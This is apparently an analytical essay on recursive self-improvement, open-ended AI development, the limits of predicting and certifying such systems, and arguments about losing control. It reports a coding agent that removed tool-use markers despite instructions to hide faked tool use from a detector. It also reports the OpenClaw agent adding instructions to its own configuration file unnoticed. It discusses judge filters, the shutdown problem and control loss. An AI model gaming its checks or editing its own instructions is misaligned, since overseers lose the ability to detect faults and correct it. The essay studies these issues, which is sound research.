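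After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A human programmer might have made the same changes. The agents learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model pick the best attempt. These changes also helped when the agents used other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of a sample of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

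Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what had kept the growth going. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, however good its descendants became, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive, so each new agent had to build on the latest working version, and one poor change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

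The comparison with the unchanging modifier is fairly good evidence that the agents got better at improving themselves, since both versions used the same language model and the same tests. But the tests and the self-modification both involved editing code, so practice at one was also practice at the other. A run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks, the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed, and the frozen model limited what changes to the surrounding code could achieve.

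The system also gamed its score. In another experiment, the researchers wanted to stop the language model from pretending to use tools, such as by writing out an imaginary test run and reporting that everything had passed. They detected this using markers that the agent's code wrote whenever it really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This hid the fault from the detector without fixing it. Agents gamed their scores in this way more often when they could see the code that checked them.

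### Making the improver editable

Several later systems change how the Darwin Gödel Machine searches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This makes sense if the aim is long-term growth, because an agent that scores well today may not lead to better ones. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

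The hyperagent is the successor most directly relevant to recursion. In the original machine, a procedure written by hand turned test results into an instruction about what to improve next, and no agent could change that procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that does tasks and the part that makes improvements into a single program, and the system can edit all of it. In the main experiments, the system could not change the tests or how parents were chosen.

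On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original machine. The two differed on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. Over 100 rounds, hyperagents went from 0 to 0.710 on the first task and from 0.060 to 0.372 on the second. When the part that makes improvements could not itself change, the scores were 0 and 0.213. Hyperagents roughly matched a version of the original machine that people had adapted to each task by hand, which scored 0.590 and 0.348. Their lead over it was not statistically significant.

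The team then separately measured the ability to improve. They took the improving part from an earlier run, froze it, and gave it 50 rounds to produce better agents for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The initial improver's median gain was zero. Improvers from the hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine gained little or nothing, although that version had made progress on the other two tasks. Improvers that hyperagents had developed on paper review and robotics produced large gains. They had acquired methods that are useful for almost any task, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance over time.

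This is better evidence of recursion than a rising task score, but the starting agent scored zero on grading because it did not put its answers in the required format. An improver that has learned to notice and fix this kind of fault will show a big gain before it has improved any agent's judgement of mathematics. The paper says that its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

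### When growth continues

Good's argument for an explosion left out the difficulty of finding each further improvement. The equation

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*k*

has a place for it. *I* is the system's capability, *t* is time in years, and *c* sets the initial speed of growth. The exponent *k* states how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If *k* is 0, a more capable system improves no faster than a weak one. If *k* is 1, twice the capability gives twice the speed, and if *k* is 2, it gives four times the speed.

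Starting from *I* = 1, the solution is

*I*(*t*) = [1 + (1 − *k*) · *c* · *t*]^(1/(1 − *k*))

for every *k* except 1, where it is *e*^(*ct*). With *c* = 0.1, growth starts at 10 percent a year whatever the value of *k*, but the cases soon diverge:

| *k* | Years from 1 to 2 | Years from 2 to 4 | Years from 4 to 8 | *I* after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.72 |
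| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | no finite value |

For *k* = 2, the formula becomes 1/(1 − 0.1*t*). It reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and it has no finite value at ten years. No real machine can follow it that far, so the equation must stop being true before then. Yampolskiy mentions physical limits on the speed and energy use of computation. Some tasks also have a maximum level of performance, such as perfect play in draughts.

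Diminishing returns alone do not stop growth. At *k* = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but capability eventually passes any level. No value of *k* fits the compiler that improves by 20 percent, then 3 percent, then nothing, because the equation has no ceiling.

A short record also makes *k* hard to estimate. With *k* = 1.1, capability goes to infinity after 100 years, but after ten years it is 2.87, barely above the 2.72 of exponential growth. The estimate depends on the measure of capability, too. If the length of the tasks a system can do grows exponentially, the logarithm of that length grows linearly, so the same history gives *k* = 1 for length and *k* = 0 for its logarithm. A percentage score is even worse, because it must flatten as it approaches 100.

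The philosopher David Chalmers argues, in Yampolskiy's summary, that a series of machines, each slightly better than its maker, would end in superintelligence. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. In the equation, this means that *k* is 1. The thesis may be true, but the argument can't be evidence for it because it assumes it.

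*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) describes a mathematical model in which improvement is fast. The model contains a fixed set of programs, each of which produces other programs with certain probabilities. The system runs its current program and switches to the resulting program if it scores better. In one example, a program has a 1 in 4 chance of producing the best program directly, which would take four attempts on average. It also has a 1 in 4 chance of producing a helper that produces the best program 3 times out of 4. Using the helper when it turns up cuts the average to 2.67 attempts.

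Wang simulated sets of up to about a million programs and found that the number of steps to the best one grew only with the logarithm of the size of the set, so doubling the number of programs added a roughly constant number of steps. But the search relies on the score measuring how quickly a program will lead to the best one, and Wang notes that computing this score beforehand took longer than trying every program in turn.

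### Who judges the improvement

Real systems that improve themselves also need some signal that a change was good, and that signal has to stand in for a person's judgement. Proof checkers and software tests are the most reliable signals. Written grading rules and the opinions of other models are weaker, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work is the weakest. In research from 2024 to 2026, the strongest self-improvement occurred where the checks were most reliable. When the check is weak, a system can mistake its errors for improvements and build on them.

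Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, collect evidence that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Training each generation of a model on text from the one before can also lead to model collapse, in which the output becomes less varied. This could stop growth even in a system that was good at redesigning itself, because its training data would deteriorate.

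AERA and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoided these problems by using external feedback. AERA checked its predictions against what happened, and a benchmark scored the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents. But once an agent solves most of a fixed benchmark, the score can no longer guide further growth, and somebody has to supply a harder benchmark. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another successor, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but keeps them fixed for a period at a time so that the agents have a stable target. The drawback is that the standard for judging the agents also changes.

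A good test also does not determine what is worth testing. Checking whether a faster training program gives correct results is a technical problem, and tools for it will probably improve. But the choice to work on speed rather than something else comes before any check, and people made that choice in every system described so far.

### A threshold for self-improvement

Turing's comparison with an atomic pile resembles an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who believed there was a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines. A machine below that level can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can build machines as complex as itself or more so. Von Neumann concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs two parts, the working machine and a description of it that the machine can copy and use.

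Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a similar threshold for self-improvement at introspection, by which they mean a system's capacity to simulate its own operation and judge what a change would do. Their mathematical basis is a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own complete description. The simplest case is a program that prints its own source code. They construct a program that simulates itself, modifies its description and compares the results. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

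Zhang and colleagues argue that today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model can comment on its own reasoning, sometimes usefully, but it has no access to an adequate description of its own parameters and the process that runs them. This is their assessment of current designs and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They give no number for the threshold.

Growth probably does not require this kind of self-knowledge. Evolution produced more complex organisms from simpler ones, and none of them had to understand its own genome. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by trial and error without ever seeing the parameters of the language model they ran on. A system could also write the training program for a successor without being able to simulate itself. Introspection would probably make the search much faster, because a system that can predict the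 effect of a change does not need to try as many.

### How far AI now builds AI

The largest experiment in machines improving machines is happening inside AI companies, where language models help write and test the code for their successors. Unlike a seed program left to grow by itself, this process also involves thousands of people and a great deal of new computing power. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives unusually detailed figures. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models' abilities, but the essay states many of the figures' weaknesses.

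In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

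Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without changing the results. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so it doesn't show how much faster real training has become.

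In another test, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Training a model with weak supervision was known to give worse results than training it on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

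The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. In 64 percent of cases, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. This comparison favours the model because the researcher had gone wrong every time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Another Claude model judged both comparisons.

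Anthropic reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from seven. The shorter doubling time could mean that *k* is above 1, but it could also mean that *c* has risen. *c* covers everything outside the feedback loop, including money, computing power and the number of researchers, all of which the industry has been adding. The essay's own examples show the trend less clearly. Task length rises from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, a factor of about 22, and then to 12 hours a year after that, a factor of 8.

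The feedback may also be weaker than the coding figures suggest, because the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole (a rule from computing called Amdahl's law). Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The project then takes 56 percent as long as before, a speed-up of 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Further growth then depends on automating the review, which depends on how far people can trust one AI to judge another's work.

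Anthropic says "we are not there yet" on full recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and develops its own successor. It considers three futures: progress levels off, AI does most of the work while people continue to set the direction, or models build their successors alone. The company does not rule out the third, but thinks the evidence points towards the second. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a stronger prediction from the industry, that Claude will discover "compute multipliers entirely by itself" and that their number will then grow faster and faster, which is the behaviour that *k* above 1 describes. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share what they know about it.

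Researchers disagree about how long the remaining steps will take, and whether they will happen at all. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents. Clune put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five. He also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build one. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, was less sure that it will happen. He thought the main gap was verification, because a system that can't tell whether its new version is any good may stop after the first loop. He added that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

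## What open-ended development means and how far it can be foreseen

People who hope to grow a general intelligence want its development to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new abilities and ideas. A system can keep improving without doing this. If a program made itself slightly faster every week, for example, its creator could soon predict next year's speed. Open-ended development is harder to plan for, because a creator can't easily prepare for something new. How much harder depends on what counts as new and on whether the creator keeps watching.

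### Products that are new and learnable

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) report that the earliest use of "open-ended" for intelligent machines they could find dates from 1969. Its author argued that nobody could prove a machine intelligent by comparing its performance with a person's, because the list of tasks people can master never ends. Sigaud and colleagues call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. They admit that this definition includes trivial cases, such as an agent whose goal is to count to ever higher numbers, if the observer considers each number new.

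Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness more strictly. An observer watches a system's products one after another, such as game strategies, scientific papers or versions of the system's own code, and tries to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products, and E stands for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if its products are both novel and learnable.

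Novelty means that for every *t* and every *T* > *t* there is some *T*′ > *T* with

E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

However badly an observer who stopped learning at *t* predicts one product, a later product will be harder still. Learnability means that for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

An observer who has watched longer therefore predicts the same product better. The losses in this table are invented and apply to an observer who already knows how the clock works and how the noise varies. A loss of 0 means a perfect prediction.

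| Source | Stops at product 10, predicts 20 | Stops at product 10, predicts 40 | Stops at product 30, predicts 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television noise | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Open-ended source | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The clock never becomes harder to predict. Television noise is always hard to predict, but product 40 is no harder than product 20, and more watching doesn't help. With the open-ended source, the prediction loss rises from 10 to 30 for the observer who stopped at product 10, but watching twenty more products brings it back down to 10. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that someone keeps switching to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise. It can keep surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable because the old channels contain no clues about the next one.

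Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it. In an example from the same paper, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student can learn a lot, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them. It also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a suitable order may find them open-ended until they start to forget the earlier ones, since they will struggle with an article on the chain rule if they have forgotten what a derivative is. The observer must also choose how to measure the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise they could ignore what the system produces and find novelty in something they made up themselves.

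No finite record can confirm that a system is open-ended, because the definition covers an unlimited future. Hughes and colleagues therefore also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. They apply this to AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. AdA kept acquiring unexpected skills for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off. They attribute the leveling off to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. An observer who saw only the first three weeks could not have distinguished AdA from a system that would keep producing novelty forever.

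### Goals that form during development

A system can meet Hughes and colleagues' definition while its goal stays the same. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) require more in *Open Ended Intelligence*, where they criticise Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's widely used definition of intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Hutter's AIXI fits this definition well, since it has a reward to maximise and a fixed channel between itself and the world. Weinbaum and Veitas object that the definition takes for granted the agent, the environment, the boundary between them and the goal. They think general intelligence begins earlier, when a system forms the problems it will later solve, and they call this process open-ended intelligence.

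On one account, open-ended development starts with a population of interacting parts and no agent. Some parts happen to affect each other more often than they affect the rest. If frequent interactions tend to become more frequent, much as connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together, these parts form a cluster with an increasingly distinct boundary. The cluster may come to keep certain quantities within limits, as a body regulates its temperature, and it has something like values only once it does so. On this account, values can't guide development from the start because development produces them.

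The resulting agent can go on changing. Weinbaum and Veitas say it has a "fluid identity" if it replaces only some of its parts at a time while still working as a whole. If each change replaces a random 5 percent of the parts, only about 8 percent of the original parts will remain after fifty changes, even though each version shares 95 percent of its parts with the one before. An observer who compares only neighbouring versions could easily miss how much the system has changed.

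Weinbaum and Veitas also hold that nobody can deduce the outcome of such a process beforehand or infer it from similar cases, because each interaction is unique. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it on a working system. They propose to measure open-ended intelligence by how strongly the parts depend on each other and how many different states the whole can take, but leave open how to combine the two. Their claim about prediction is too strong if it covers every feature of the outcome. Nobody can foresee the exact shape of a snowflake, for example, but its sixfold pattern can be predicted from the crystal structure of ice.

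Goertzel's essay in *Open-Ended Motivations* applies Weinbaum's ideas to the goals of an artificial general intelligence. Goertzel writes that an observer looking back can often identify goals that an open-ended system was implicitly pursuing, but that it is generally impossible or infeasible to say, before the system transforms itself, which goals it will seem to have afterwards. He does expect the system to keep trying to survive as an individual and to become something that its present self could not understand. Knowing this would help a creator very little, since a system could pursue both aims by cooperating with people or by displacing them.

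Goertzel acknowledges that he has not spelled out his arguments in detail. Identifying goals in hindsight is also less reliable than it sounds, because the same action can fit different goals, as with Yudkowsky's sponge. A longer record of behaviour rules out more goals, but the remaining ones may still lead to different behaviour in a new situation. So an observer may be wrong about a system's goals even when those goals have not changed.

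### A maximiser, a game program and a child

Suppose an AI has only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and keeps inventing new machines to do it. If an engineer can learn from the earlier machines and still finds later ones surprising, the sequence of designs is open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, but the sequence of goals isn't, because the goal never changes. Whether the AI counts as open-ended therefore depends on which of its products the observer looks at. For Weinbaum and Veitas, the AI isn't open-ended at all, because someone gave it the goal. Goertzel agrees, and adds that covering the universe with paperclips would destroy the system's own individuality. He would class it with physical processes such as an atom bomb, not as a general intelligence. That wouldn't make it less dangerous, but its creator can foresee what it will be trying to do in a hundred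 years, which Goertzel thinks is impossible for an open-ended system.

Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves show a similar split. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a Go program related to AlphaZero, as open-ended for expert players. It won with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. People played better against it after studying its games, but it kept finding strategies that beat them. An observer who knew perfect play would find nothing new in it. An average player would be surprised early on, but would stop learning once its games became too strange to follow. The novelty must eventually run out, because a board has a finite number of positions. The rules, the aim of winning and the division between player and board never change, so a game program does not meet Weinbaum and Veitas's standard.

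A child meets both standards, at least within a lifetime. Parents go on being surprised, but they can usually predict their child better than a stranger can. Children also set their own goals, and others can influence which goals they adopt. Sigaud and colleagues call agents with these two traits autotelic and teachable. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2014) describes how the boundary between self and surroundings shifts as a child grows. It draws on the psychologist Robert Kegan, who thought that what belongs to the self at one stage becomes something the child can look at from outside at the next.

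The child is also the best evidence that people can partly foresee such development. Parents don't know what career a baby will choose, but they can expect it to learn to talk. Psychologists also describe stages that most children pass through in much the same order. Weinbaum and Veitas attribute this regularity to genes and to the fairly stable influence of parents, peers and society. They don't think development has to be predictable, but they have no experiment that separates these causes. If they are right, a seed program that grows up in very different surroundings might not pass through familiar stages. Parents can also draw on what people have learned from billions of earlier children, whereas the first system grown from a new seed has no predecessors. Turing expected a teacher to predict a machine best when it came from a well-tried design.

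### What Rice's theorem rules out

A creator who can't learn from predecessors might study the code instead, but no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever do something unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

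Such a checker can't exist, because it would solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever output the word "launch". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without showing its output, then outputs "launch" if P finishes. The new program outputs "launch" if and only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. No computer can do this, which is also why no computer can run AIXI.

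The theorem covers only behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that an algorithm can check properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. Testing can also confirm some behaviours, though it can't rule them out. For example, if a program outputs "launch" for some input, a tester who runs it on more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually find out, but if it never does, the tester will never be sure.

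The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only ever outputs "hello" will never output "launch". Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make this their main argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Creators could start with a few components proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This method yields infinitely many safe programs, although it excludes many others that may also be safe.

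One proposed design adds a filter to a model. A second program, the judge, checks each output, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a harmless default answer. Everything the system returns is therefore either approved by the judge or the default, even when nobody could have predicted the model's output. Without the filter, a creator could in principle test the model on every possible input, but there are about 10²⁴ inputs of just ten characters, which is too many to test.

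The filter works only if the model always finishes its computation, which an ordinary neural network does. Melo and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop as an agent. The loop may never end, and the judge has approved only single outputs, which could still be harmful in combination. A limit on the number of steps ensures that the loop ends, and the creator can then, in principle, check the behaviour of the whole loop. The main practical difficulty is writing the judge, because recognising a harmful plan, unlike blocking the word "launch", requires knowledge of the world and a definition of harm.

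Gumbau Mezquita replies that a creator who has certified one fixed system still doesn't know what it will turn into. No algorithm can determine, for every system that is now safe, whether it will stay safe after its next self-modification. This result applies Rice's theorem to the change instead of the system, so it too allows proofs about particular cases. For example, a program that prints 1, then rewrites itself to print 2, then 3, and so on, changes its behaviour with every rewrite but will clearly never print a negative number.

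Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting automatic certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. The counting program shows that this is too strong when applied to individual systems. A proof for a general intelligence would be far harder, and would also have to show that the system could not remove or get around whatever kept it safe, such as a filter.

### Processes without a shortcut

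A creator who can't get a proof might still hope to calculate where a particular seed will end up. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its result than to work through its steps. The cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues used to train language models illustrate the difference. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's previous state. After *n* steps, each cell matches the starting state of the cell *n* places to its left, reversed if *n* is odd, so one can work out the millionth row directly from the first. Rule 30 seems to have no such shortcut, so finding its millionth row apparently requires computing the rows before it.

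Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, connect this idea with open-ended growth. They measure the complexity of a system's states instead of an observer's surprise. They require that complexity keep reaching new highs without ever falling back far, and they use measures that give random noise a low score. New highs alone aren't enough, because on some measures even a program that lists all strings in order would reach them. They prove that this kind of growth can continue without limit only if the system is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about its future.

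Their proof gives good reason to think that no one can completely foresee a process that grows endlessly. But it concerns idealised systems with infinitely many possible states, which no physical computer has. Even a process that is irreducible as a whole can have features that are easy to predict. For example, however inventive a chess program becomes, a bishop that starts on a white square will never reach a black one, because bishops move only diagonally.

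A creator can also run a copy of an irreducible system in isolation and watch what it does. This takes time and computing power, but the creator learns about dangerous behaviour before releasing the system. The method works well for a program that receives no input. A system that learns from people would need the same input in the test as it will later receive outside, and nobody can supply years of future conversations.

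### Predicting the winner without the moves

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people can't predict in detail what a mind much more intelligent than theirs will do. For example, anyone who could predict every chess move AlphaZero would make could play those moves and be as strong as AlphaZero. So a weaker player must be unable to predict at least some of its moves.

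The same player can still predict the result. Chess ratings are built for this purpose. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is 0.91, and the formula needs no information about the moves. The prediction has to be the right one, though. In AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, someone who predicted before each game that AlphaZero would not lose was always right, but someone who predicted a win was usually wrong, because most games were draws.

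A forecast like this depends on knowing the player's goal. If a strong player prefers long games to won ones, a forecast based on the player's rating will be misleading. A creator who knows a system's goal can expect a more capable version to achieve it more often, even without knowing how. The paperclip maximiser is partly foreseeable for this reason. If Goertzel is right that goals change unpredictably during growth, the creator can forecast only that the system will become good at achieving whatever goals it then has, which gives little assurance that it won't harm people.

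The forecast also assumes that the player is strong in the situations that will arise. Hughes and colleagues mention a search that found ways to beat Go-playing reimplementations of AlphaZero, some simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs had become superhuman without exploring the whole game. A growing system may likewise have weaknesses that don't show in its record, so even the prediction that it will succeed is unreliable in situations unlike those it has already met.

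### Whether a safety certificate can last

For a creator, the most important forecast is whether the system will stay safe. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that an early check can't settle this for an open-ended system. They write *M*ₜ for what the observer has learned by time *t*, and *h*(*A*) for the harm that a product *A* would do. The observer's estimate of the risk is

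*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ].

A product is acceptable if this estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. The certificate fails if there are two later products, *A* and *B*, with *B* coming after *A*, such that

*R*ₜ(*A*) ≤ ε and *R*ₜ(*B*) > ε.

Novelty means that some later products will be harder to predict, so the products an observer can assess well at time *t* may not be representative of those that follow. This is a convincing argument against relying on a single early check. Someone who has tested the first hundred programs written by a coding system has little evidence about kinds of program it has not yet written.

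But the argument shows only that a certificate can fail. An endless source of new melodies could meet both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions without ever harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment, meaning a mismatch with human values. A certificate can also rest on a safeguard rather than on prediction. For example, Melo and colleagues' filter blocks whatever its judge rejects, whether or not anyone predicted it.

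The formula also leaves out the most worrying case, in which the observer puts the risk of *B* below the threshold and is wrong, perhaps because *B* does harm in a way that nobody has thought of. In the case it covers, both estimates use *M*ₜ, the knowledge of the same observer at the same time, so that observer can already tell that *B* is too risky and could limit the certificate to earlier products.

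An observer who keeps learning doesn't have to rely on *M*ₜ. Just before product *T* appears, they have seen all the products up to *T* − 1, and learnability guarantees that they will predict it better than someone who stopped earlier. It doesn't guarantee that they will predict it well. Each formula in this table describes an invented system that is both novel and learnable:

| Loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) | Stopped at 10, predicts 20 | Stopped at 10, predicts 100 | Has seen 19, predicts 20 | Has seen 99, predicts 100 |
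|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* − *t* | 10 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| *T*(*T* − *t*) | 200 | 9,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 − *t*/*T* | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The observer who stopped at product 10 does worse over time in all three systems. For the observer who keeps watching, the loss on the next product stays constant if the formula is *T* − *t* and grows if it is *T*(*T* − *t*). If it is 1 − *t*/*T*, the next product becomes almost perfectly predictable, although the system remains open-ended. So the argument against a single early check doesn't automatically apply to an observer who keeps learning. Whether it applies depends on how the system's novelty compares with the observer's rate of learning, which a creator could measure by writing down a prediction before each new product appears.

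Good predictions would not be enough if the remaining errors were dangerous. Suppose that at each stage there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system produces something harmful and the observer misses it. Over 1,000 independent stages, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. To keep the total risk low, the observer would have to improve as the system grows. If the chance of a miss at stage *T* were 1/(1,000 × *T*), the total risk over a million stages would be about 1.4 percent.

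The observer also has to notice changes promptly. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that the AI agent OpenClaw set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues recommend limiting what a system may explore and evaluating it continuously, with tests that change as the system does.

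Human understanding sets another limit. If a system's products become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for them by Hughes and colleagues' definition, but it may keep developing. People would then be like the average Go player, who can watch every game and still not improve. Hughes and colleagues therefore want open-ended systems that can explain their discoveries to human observers as they go. Even an observer who understands each step and sees a danger coming will need a way to stop or redirect the system.

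## What control over a growing system is, and the argument that it is lost

A creator who sees a growing system go wrong might want to shut it down, or to correct it and let it carry on. These take different powers. In ordinary speech, "control" can mean any of at least five things:

- specifying the result in advance and getting it;
- predicting what the system will do;
- steering, which means changing the course of its growth while it is under way;
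- stopping its growth or its operation;
- being obeyed, which means that the system does something because the creator asks for it.

A creator can lose some of these and keep others. A parent can specify very little about a baby but can steer the child for years by teaching and example. Once the child grows up, the parent may have no say in what the child does but still predict it better than anyone else. A traditional plant breeder can steer by choosing which trees to cross, and can stop by digging up the seedlings, unless the seeds have already spread into the wild. The breeder can't give a plant orders or write out the genome of a sweeter apple. The people who write a constitution specify the rules of a government in detail. After they die, they can't steer or stop anything, and they probably failed to predict most of what later governments did with the rules, but officials may go on obeying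 the text for centuries.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives examples from biology. People bred dogs from wolves, and one experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were released to solve. The fox breeders chose the parents of each generation, while the people who released the toads did not control which ones bred afterward.

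Stopping a system, one of the five powers, often depends on the system's obedience. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives three requirements for a system that its creator can stop on request. The system must shut down when asked, must not try to prevent the request, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without the competence requirement the problem would be trivial, since a system that does nothing is easy to stop. The second requirement is needed because a creator doesn't control a system that always shuts down on request but talks the creator out of making the request.

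### The argument that control is lost

The argument has five premises:

1. The creator fixes only the seed and its early surroundings.
2. The grown system's goals depend on what it later experiences and how it changes itself.
3. The creator can't check those goals well enough to find serious errors.
4. An able system protects the goals it has.
5. The system eventually becomes too powerful for the creator to overrule.

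It follows that after some point the creator can no longer correct errors in the system's goals. If the goals contain no serious error, though, the creator could lose every kind of control and still get a good result. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) assume that it isn't catastrophic in itself for humanity to lose control of its destiny, though they call this assumption contestable. They draw a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how failures combine. In it, a seed AI causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold, including that the AI does not make its own goals safe and that nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

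Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, but the chance that all five premises are true can be low even if each one is likely. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. At 70 percent each, it is 17 percent. A low figure wouldn't show that control is secure, because a creator might lose it in some other way.

### How far a creator's influence reaches

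After writing the seed, creators can go on teaching the system, paying for its computers and rejecting versions they dislike. The creators of the self-improving systems built so far also chose the tests. The claim that a creator fixes only the start therefore describes a goal that some people have for seed AI, which a creator doesn't have to adopt.

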